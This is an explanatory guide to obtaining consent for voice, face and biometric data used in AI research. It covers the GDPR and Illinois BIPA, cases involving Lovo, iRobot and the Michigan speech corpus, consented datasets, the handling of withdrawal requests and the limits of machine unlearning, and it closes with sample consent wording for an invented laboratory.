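Under the GDPR, *biometric data* is personal data that is produced by technical processing of someone's physical or behavioural characteristics and can uniquely identify them. An ordinary photograph or voice recording is personal data, but it isn't automatically biometric data. If an organisation processes biometric data to identify someone, Article 9 puts that data in a special category, along with information about health and religion. The organisation then needs one of the article's exceptions as well as one of the six ordinary legal bases. For raters, the obvious exception is *explicit consent*, such as ticking a box beside a sentence that describes the use. Another exception covers scientific research, but it depends on EU or national law.

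The same file can therefore change category depending on how a laboratory uses it. A laboratory that only types up spoken explanations isn't using voices to identify people. It probably is if it also runs software that compares each new voice with the stored ones to catch anyone who signs up twice. Some transcription services can recognise speakers, so a team should check the settings before uploading anything.

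Illinois has the best-known American law on the subject, dating from 2008. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Biometric Information Privacy Act* (2017 copy), a private organisation must do three things before it collects someone's biometric identifier:

- tell her in writing that it is collecting or storing the identifier;
- tell her in writing the specific purpose, and how long it will collect, store and use the identifier; and
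- get a written release from her.

The law covers fingerprints, voiceprints and scans of hand or face geometry, but not photographs. Since 2024 an electronic signature has been enough for the release. The law doesn't apply to state or local government agencies, so it may not cover a public university, though it still covers a company working with one. People can sue for $1,000 over a negligent violation and $5,000 over an intentional or reckless one. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB2979* (2024) amended the law to limit each person to one recovery for repeated collection of the same identifier. A federal appeals court has since applied that limit to older cases, and experts expect settlements to shrink, according to Law360's *Biggest Illinois Decisions Of 2026* (2026).

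The two laws differ on employee consent. Under Illinois law, a written release can be one that an employee signs as a condition of employment. European regulators doubt that such consent is freely given. xAI's demand to record its tutors' faces and voices would have been much easier to defend in Illinois than in France, provided that the paperwork described the purpose and the storage period.

It is still unclear whether training an AI on speech creates a voiceprint. In May 2026 journalists, podcasters and voice actors filed nine class actions in Chicago, alleging that companies including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft had trained voice models on their recordings without asking. Industry experts told Meisel that the cases could depend on whether the alleged voiceprints can identify anyone. MediaPost's *Google, Meta Seek Dismissal Of Voice Actors' Suits* (2026) reported in August that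 two of the defendants had asked judges to dismiss the cases.

Meta has had mixed results in other voice cases. A California judge let an Illinois woman's claim continue because the parties still disputed whether Meta had obtained her recordings in a way that could identify her (Law360, *Meta Fails To Knock Out BIPA Voiceprint Privacy Claims*). In September a judge dismissed a suit against Meta under California law because the plaintiff had authorised the use of his voice data (Kimery, 2026, *Meta defeats California voiceprint suit as judge finds data use authorized*). A team that records people in Illinois would be wise to get the written release even if it has a good argument that it never makes voiceprints.

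### Voice actors hired for "research"

Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage are voice actors in New York. They sued Lovo, a company that sells computer-generated narration, after hearing a podcast narrated by what sounded like Lehrman's voice. In *Opinion and Order* (Oetken, 2025), the federal judge decided which claims could continue, taking the actors' account as true, as courts do at that stage.

According to that account, an anonymous user of the freelance marketplace Fiverr paid Lehrman $1,200 in May 2020 to make recordings for "research purposes only". The user described the research as internal and academic and, at Lehrman's request, guaranteed that the scripts would not be used for any other project. Sage had asked a similar question in October 2019, and her client told her that she was reading "test scripts for radio ads" that nobody outside the company would hear. She received $400. Lovo's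 lawyers later identified Lehrman's client as a Lovo employee, and the actors allege that Sage's client was one of the company's founders.

Lovo sold subscribers a copy of Lehrman's voice under the name Kyle Snow and a copy of Sage's under the name Sally Coleman. It also played Sage's real voice alongside the copy in a pitch to investors, then put the presentation on YouTube. When the actors complained in 2023, Lovo answered that its use was "fully permissioned" and that sales were negligible. It also said it had removed both characters, which the actors dispute.

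In July 2025 Judge Oetken let several claims continue, including one for breach of contract. Lovo had argued that New York law requires a written agreement for a promise with no end date. The judge found that the chat messages met this requirement, even though Lovo's people used screen names, because the messages set out the recordings, the price and the limits on use. A researcher who reassures a hesitant rater in a platform's chat window may therefore add a term to a contract. The actors could also sue under New York's civil rights law, which restricts commercial use of a person's voice without written consent.

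The judge dismissed the fraud claims because the actors had received the agreed pay and because New York law usually treats a promise that the other side never meant to keep as a matter for contract law. He also dismissed the claim that Lovo had infringed copyright by training its general voice model on the recordings, but allowed the actors to rewrite that claim. Lovo asked him to reject the new version too in its *Memorandum of Law in Support of Defendant’s Motion to Dismiss* (2025).

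On 28 May 2026, a judge paused the voice actors' suit against Lovo after the company filed for Chapter 7 bankruptcy, in which a company sells what it owns and closes. Lovo listed $245,224 of assets and $17,788 of liabilities, according to Bloomberg Law's *Voice Actors’ Suit Against Lovo Paused Amid AI Firm’s Bankruptcy* (2026). No court has ruled on whether the actors' account is true, and there may be little money left even if it is. A buyer could also want the company's voice data. People who record their voices for a small company should be able to find out what happens to the files if it fails.

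### Test robots in people's homes

The actors asked what their recordings were for and say they got false answers. The people who tested robot vacuum cleaners for iRobot signed agreements that did mention machine learning.

In December 2022 MIT Technology Review reported that pictures taken by test versions of iRobot's Roomba had reached social media, including one of a woman on the toilet. iRobot said the pictures came from development robots that it had given only to employees and paid collectors. PetaPixel's *Robot Vacuum Took Photo of Woman on Toilet* (2022) repeats the company's account that these people had agreed in writing that the robots would send data, including video, back to the company for training. According to iRobot, each robot also had a sticker warning that it was recording, and the company had advised people to keep anything sensitive, "including children", out of the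 robot's way.

The company wouldn't show reporters the agreements, but the magazine later quoted one in a second article, which the blog Kowatek reposted as *Roomba testers feel misled after intimate images ended up on Facebook*. The agreement let iRobot use text, video, images and audio for purposes such as trade shows and "internal training including machine learning and object detection".

iRobot sent its pictures to Scale AI, the company behind the Outlier platform, for people to label the objects in them, because vision systems usually learn from labelled pictures. Most people would take "internal" to mean that the pictures stay inside the company. Some ended up in a private Facebook group for Venezuelan gig workers and then reached journalists, according to Marketplace's *How private images captured by a robot vacuum ended up online*. About a dozen testers told the magazine that they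 felt misled and hadn't agreed to share their homes with a global supply chain, according to IAPP's *Roomba beta testers claim iRobot misled them about personal data usage* (2023). iRobot's chief executive, Colin Angle, replied that the company had sold no customer data, and distinguished customers from testers. He also told the magazine that iRobot was ending its relationship with the provider that had leaked the pictures, HotHardware reported.

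The testers knew who wanted the pictures and that they would train an AI, which is more than many raters learn. One more sentence, saying that people at other companies would look at the pictures and mark the objects in them, would have made the testers much more likely to shut the bathroom door.

The sticker was meant to warn everyone else in the house, but visitors who read it learned only that the robot was recording, and it was no use to small children. The company left testers to protect these people, although the testers knew less than the company did about where the pictures would go.

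### Office hours from the 1990s

In February 2024 an engineer at Google DeepMind received a sponsored message on LinkedIn offering speech recordings and student papers from the University of Michigan for training language models. A firm called Catalyst Research Alliance advertised the collection. The price was $15,595 for 85 hours of recordings, $12,595 for 829 papers, or $25,000 for both, according to Gizmodo's *University of Michigan Says It’s Not Selling Student Data to AI Companies*. The recordings included study groups and office hours.

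The speech came from the Michigan Corpus of Academic Spoken English. While recording, the researchers wanted to find out whether grammar and vocabulary books reflected how people really spoke at a university (Doyle, 1999, *Project probes the mysteries of academic language*). They also hoped to improve teaching materials for people learning English. They eventually recorded more than 190 hours at 152 events (Simpson, Lee and Leicher, 2003, *MICASE Manual*).

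A university spokesperson told The Daily Beast, for *Is the University of Michigan Is Selling Student Data to Train AI?*, that student volunteers had contributed the recordings and papers "under signed consent" and that the material contained no names. According to the manual, however, only the main speakers at each event agreed in writing, and the other participants agreed aloud. The free sample that Catalyst offered included a lecture on cellular biotechnology from 1 February 1999. The manual lists an 83-minute lecture with the same title and four speakers, some of whom may never have signed anything.

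The researchers paid attention to what the speakers had consented to. They used each file's header to record any limits on quoting the transcript, and they planned to withhold some of the sound because of restrictions in the speakers' consent. They also required advance permission, and possibly a fee, for commercial uses "such as for textbooks or tests". A student might therefore have expected a snippet of her speech to appear in an English textbook, but even if she attended the dissertation defence on artificial intelligence that is in the corpus, she could hardly have expected her speech to be used to train a chatbot.

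The University of Michigan said a new vendor had sent out inaccurate information, that it had told the vendor to stop, and that student data had never been for sale. It didn't say which information was inaccurate. The vendor made no sales and removed the Michigan data from its website, according to an update to 404 Media's original report, *University of Michigan Sells Recordings of Study Groups and Office Hours*. The corpus is still free for study, research and teaching on the university's website, which directs users to another archive, TalkBank, for the audio.

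Michigan's case is the most useful of the three for an honest research team because nobody seems to have lied to the speakers. The recordings outlasted the purpose the speakers had in mind when they agreed.

### Collections built for AI from the start

Sony AI built the image dataset FHIBE to try to show that a team can collect pictures of people for AI with proper consent. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Alice Xiang and colleagues, Nature, 2025) describes the dataset, which contains 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people from 81 countries and territories. Developers can use it to check whether a vision system works equally well for people of different ages, skin tones and ancestries.

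Participants in Sony AI's dataset learned before they agreed that their pictures and details would be used for AI. Sony AI required pay of at least the local minimum wage. Participants can withdraw at any time and keep the money, and Sony AI will remove their pictures from the dataset. The researchers also edited out bystanders and visible personal information. Under the terms of use, people may use the pictures to measure or reduce bias, but not to train AI systems for other purposes.

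These protections are expensive, because recruiting, paying and checking nearly 2,000 people costs far more per picture than copying photographs from the web. The process produced about five pictures per person, which is enough for a test, but web-scraped training sets contain millions or billions of images. FHIBE therefore supports the claim that developers can test systems on pictures of people who agreed, but it is weak evidence that they could train large systems that way. Paying minimum wage also doesn't guarantee that people choose freely, since a payment that is trivial in Tokyo may be hard to refuse elsewhere. And Sony AI can't delete a picture from the computer of someone who has already downloaded it.

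Speech recordings can be collected with consent on a larger scale. The Speech Accessibility Project, at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, pays volunteers with diverse speech patterns to record samples so that voice assistants will understand them better. Its *About the project* states that the recordings will train machine-learning models. The current package contains 1,090 hours, more than five times as much as the Michigan corpus. According to the project's *Conduct research through the project*, anyone who wants the package must sign a data use agreement and submit a one-page proposal.

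Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft support the project, and all five are defendants in the Chicago lawsuits. They evidently know how to collect speech with consent, but volunteers for this project have an unusually good reason to agree, because it improves systems that currently fail them. A company that wants voices for an ordinary narration product would probably have to pay more or accept fewer recordings.

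### When a rater asks to withdraw

Suppose a rater records her explanations for the invented laboratory on 1 March and the deadline for withdrawing is 1 April. What the laboratory can do for her depends on when she writes to withdraw.

On 10 March it can do nearly everything. It can look up her code, delete the audio and the transcript, and tell the transcription company to delete its copies. This works only if somebody has listed every place the files went, including the recruitment platform and the backups. Many backup systems take a few weeks to overwrite old files, so it is safer to promise deletion "within 30 days" than "immediately".

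On 1 April the laboratory deletes the list that connects codes to platform IDs, after which it can no longer find her labels. Under Article 11 of the GDPR, an organisation that can't identify a person doesn't have to keep extra information just to answer that person's requests. Her rights apply again if she supplies information that identifies her. She can do little to prove that a particular click was hers, but she can support a claim to a recording by sending a sample of her voice or repeating what she said. The laboratory therefore can't truthfully say that it is unable to find her recording while it still keeps the audio. Software that alters the pitch of a voice makes matching harder, but it leaves her accent, her turns of phrase and anything she mentioned about her life.

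After publication, the laboratory can remove a participant's recording from its own copy and release a new version without it. Article 19 of the GDPR also requires organisations to tell everyone who received the data about an erasure, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. A laboratory that puts its files on an open web page doesn't know who downloaded them. If it instead asks recipients to sign an agreement, as the Speech Accessibility Project does, it can write to each of them. The agreement can oblige them to delete the file, although some may ignore the message.

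### Removing a recording from a trained model

Deleting a recording doesn't change a model that has already been trained on it. Each training example slightly changes millions or billions of numbers in the model, and all the other examples change those numbers too, so the model has no separate file for each recording.

The law doesn't always require a team to undo training on a rater's data after the rater withdraws. Under the GDPR, withdrawing consent doesn't make earlier processing unlawful. What happens to the model depends partly on whether it still contains personal data. The European Data Protection Board took the view in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous. For it to count as anonymous, its developer has to show that the chance of extracting someone's data is insignificant. Regulators can go further when a company misused the data. In 2021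 the US Federal Trade Commission made the photo company Everalbum delete face-recognition models built from its users' pictures.

The reliable way to remove a recording's influence from a model is to retrain the model without it. This might take hours for a small model that scores chatbot answers, but it can cost millions of dollars for a large voice or language model, so developers won't do it each time one person withdraws.

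Developers can reduce the cost by planning for withdrawals. Bourtoule and colleagues proposed one way in *Machine Unlearning* (2021). They split the data into separate parts, train a small model on each, and combine the models' predictions. A withdrawal then affects only one part. If there are $S$ parts and $k$ people withdraw, and each person's data is in one part chosen at random, the expected share of the parts that need retraining is

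$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{S}\right)^k.$$

If a developer splits the training data into 20 parts and trains a separate model on each, one withdrawal means redoing 5% of the training. Twenty withdrawals mean redoing about 64%, so splitting the data soon saves much less retraining unless the developer collects requests and handles them together. Models trained on separate parts also tend to be less accurate, and developers don't usually build large chatbots this way.

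*Machine unlearning* more generally means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data. If $A(D)$ is the model that training produces from a dataset $D$, and $x$ is the withdrawn recording, an unlearning method $U$ should give

$$U(A(D), x) \approx A(D \setminus \{x\}),$$

where the right-hand side is the model trained from scratch without $x$. Most methods for large models adjust the existing numbers instead of starting again. This is cheap, but it is hard to check that the result is close to the model on the right, because avoiding that second training run was the whole point.

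The model may also still contain information that it appears to have forgotten. Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested this in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2025). Quantization means storing a model's numbers less precisely so that it runs on cheaper hardware. With unlearning methods designed to preserve the model's other abilities, models retained about 21% of the supposedly forgotten knowledge at full precision and about 83% when each number was stored in only four bits. A customer who quantizes a model could therefore accidentally undo most of the unlearning that its developer had honestly reported as successful.

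Many speech systems can now imitate someone from a short sample, whether or not she was in the training data, so even perfect retraining without her recordings wouldn't stop them from copying her voice. Kim and colleagues, in *Do Not Mimic My Voice* (2025), therefore train the system to respond to a listed person's voice by producing speech in other, varying voices. This is closer to what most people want when they ask a company to forget their voice, but it protects them only against that company's system, and the company has to be able to recognise the voice in order to refuse to copy it.

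Lovo's case involves both kinds of removal. The actors allege that the company made named copies of their voices and also trained its general model on their recordings. Lovo could easily stop offering Kyle Snow, the alleged copy of Lehrman's voice. Removing Lehrman's influence from the general model would be much harder, and few listeners could tell whether Lovo had done it.

A team can promise to leave a person's data out of future training, which is entirely within its control, and to say when the next training run will replace the current model. It shouldn't promise that a model will "forget" someone. It could write, "If you write to us after [date], we will delete our copy and not train on it again. Models that we have already trained will stay as they are." Some people will refuse after reading this, but they are the ones who would have felt cheated later.

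### Specific, tiered and broad consent

Withdrawal helps people who change their minds. Reuse raises a different question, which is how much the team could ask for at the beginning.

| Kind of consent | What someone agrees to | Where it works well | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific | One named use | Voices, faces and other data that could do harm in the wrong hands | The team must ask again for anything new |
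| Tiered | Each of several uses, with its own yes or no | Collections with a few foreseeable uses | The team must keep track of who agreed to what |
| Broad | A described area of later research | Archives that researchers will use for many years | People can't judge uses that nobody has thought of |

European law leaves some room for broad consent. According to Recital 33 of the GDPR, researchers often can't fully identify their purposes when they collect data, so people should be able to consent to "certain areas of scientific research", provided that the researchers follow recognised ethical standards. The recital also supports tiered consent, in which people can agree to only some areas of research or parts of a project. Recitals guide the interpretation of the GDPR but don't create rules of their own.

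Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows people to consent to an area of scientific research if the purposes can't be fully identified when they consent. The researchers must meet ethical standards and, where the purposes allow it, let people agree to only part of the research. The Act defines scientific research as any research that can "reasonably be described as scientific", including privately funded and commercial work.

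That definition covers more commercial work than many people would guess. A company that studies how accents affect speech recognition is probably doing scientific research, even if it hopes to profit, but one that adds 10,000 voices to a product it already sells may have trouble describing this as research of any kind. Cases in between are harder to classify because AI companies often study a model while selling it. A rater in Britain who agrees to "research on speech" may be agreeing to more commercial work than she pictured, so the notice should mention companies explicitly.

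Broad consent suits labels better than recordings. A rater will seldom be worse off if someone uses her published preference labels in an unexpected way, but someone might use a recording of her voice to make a synthetic copy of it. Teams can make broad consent safer by excluding the worst uses from the start. For example, "Any speech research, but never a synthetic copy of your voice" is still broad, and most people can understand it.

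Tiered consent takes more administration, but its main requirement is that the permissions stay with the files. The Michigan researchers did this well by putting the permissions in the file headers. A separate spreadsheet is more likely to get lost, and the next team may then see only a folder of audio and assume it can use everything.

### When old recordings need new consent

A team that wants to reuse an old collection should first check what the speakers were told and whether they would recognise the new use from it. For the Michigan speakers, a new study of how lecturers use "sort of" plainly serves the original purpose. Testing whether speech recognition works on students' accents is further from that purpose, though many speakers might have accepted it as research on spoken English. Selling the files to companies that build chatbots is a different purpose. Imitating a speaker's voice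 is too, and it also carries a different kind of risk.

The team therefore needs fresh consent when the new use breaks an earlier promise, creates a synthetic voice or face, or moves the recordings from research into a product that people weren't told about, and when the storage date it gave has passed. If the team relied on consent under the GDPR, it generally needs new consent for any purpose the original consent didn't cover. The GDPR usually treats later scientific research as compatible with the original purpose, provided there are safeguards, but this doesn't extend to using the recordings in a product. In Illinois, the written notice has to state a specific purpose and period, so using voiceprints for a new purpose should require a new notice and release.

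Asking speakers for consent again is often impossible. Someone who was 19 in 1999 is now in her mid-forties, and her university email address from then has probably stopped working. A team shouldn't treat silence as agreement, because the person may never have received the message. One option is to use only the recordings of people who say yes, although they may differ from the rest. Another is to ask an ethics board whether transcripts with the personal details removed would serve the purpose, since nobody can clone a voice from a transcript. If neither works, the team should record new people. Speech isn't scarce, and paying informed volunteers for 85 new hours may well cost less than a dispute over the old recordings.

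### The invented laboratory's spoken explanations

The laboratory wants the recorded explanations because they might reveal why raters choose one answer over another. Transcripts are almost always enough for that, and audio that has been deleted can't later be leaked or sold. The laboratory should therefore transcribe the recordings, check the transcripts and delete all the audio by the withdrawal deadline, when it also deletes the link to platform IDs.

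Online workers and students who are willing to record would see this extra text after the main notice:

> You can also record a short explanation of each choice, for an extra [amount]. If you say no, you can still do the main task. Please record alone, so that we don't record other people. [Transcription company] will turn your recordings into text, and some of its staff may listen to them. We will study the text to learn why people choose one answer over another. We will not copy or publish your voice, or use it to identify you. We will delete the audio by [date]. Until then, you can ask us to delete your recordings and the text.

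Three questions follow, each with its own "yes" and "no" and neither selected in advance:

1. May we record your explanations and study the text?
2. May we also train our chatbot on the text?
3. May we also publish the text, after removing names and personal details?

A rater who grants only the first of the three permissions still earns the extra pay. Otherwise the laboratory would be buying the other two without admitting it. The laboratory stores the three answers in the same file as each transcript, so that whoever prepares the training data or the public dataset will see them.

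The laboratory doesn't plan to make voiceprints, so the Illinois law may not apply to it. But the text already gives a purpose and a deletion date, and an electronic signature from raters in Illinois would be easy to add. For raters in the EU, the laboratory has to check that the transcription company doesn't use voices to recognise people or to train its own products. If the company does either, the promise to raters about their voices is false, even if the laboratory itself keeps to it.

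Transcripts can identify people too. A rater might explain that she found an answer about asthma clearer because she is a nurse in a small town with two asthmatic sons. Someone should read every transcript before publication, which is manageable when a few dozen people give 30 short explanations each. If a rater recognises herself in a published transcript, the laboratory should remove the transcript from its own copy and from the next version, even though the withdrawal deadline has passed.

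In three years the company may decide to build a voice assistant and regret deleting the audio. It will have to find new speakers, tell them about the voice assistant, and pay them for new recordings.
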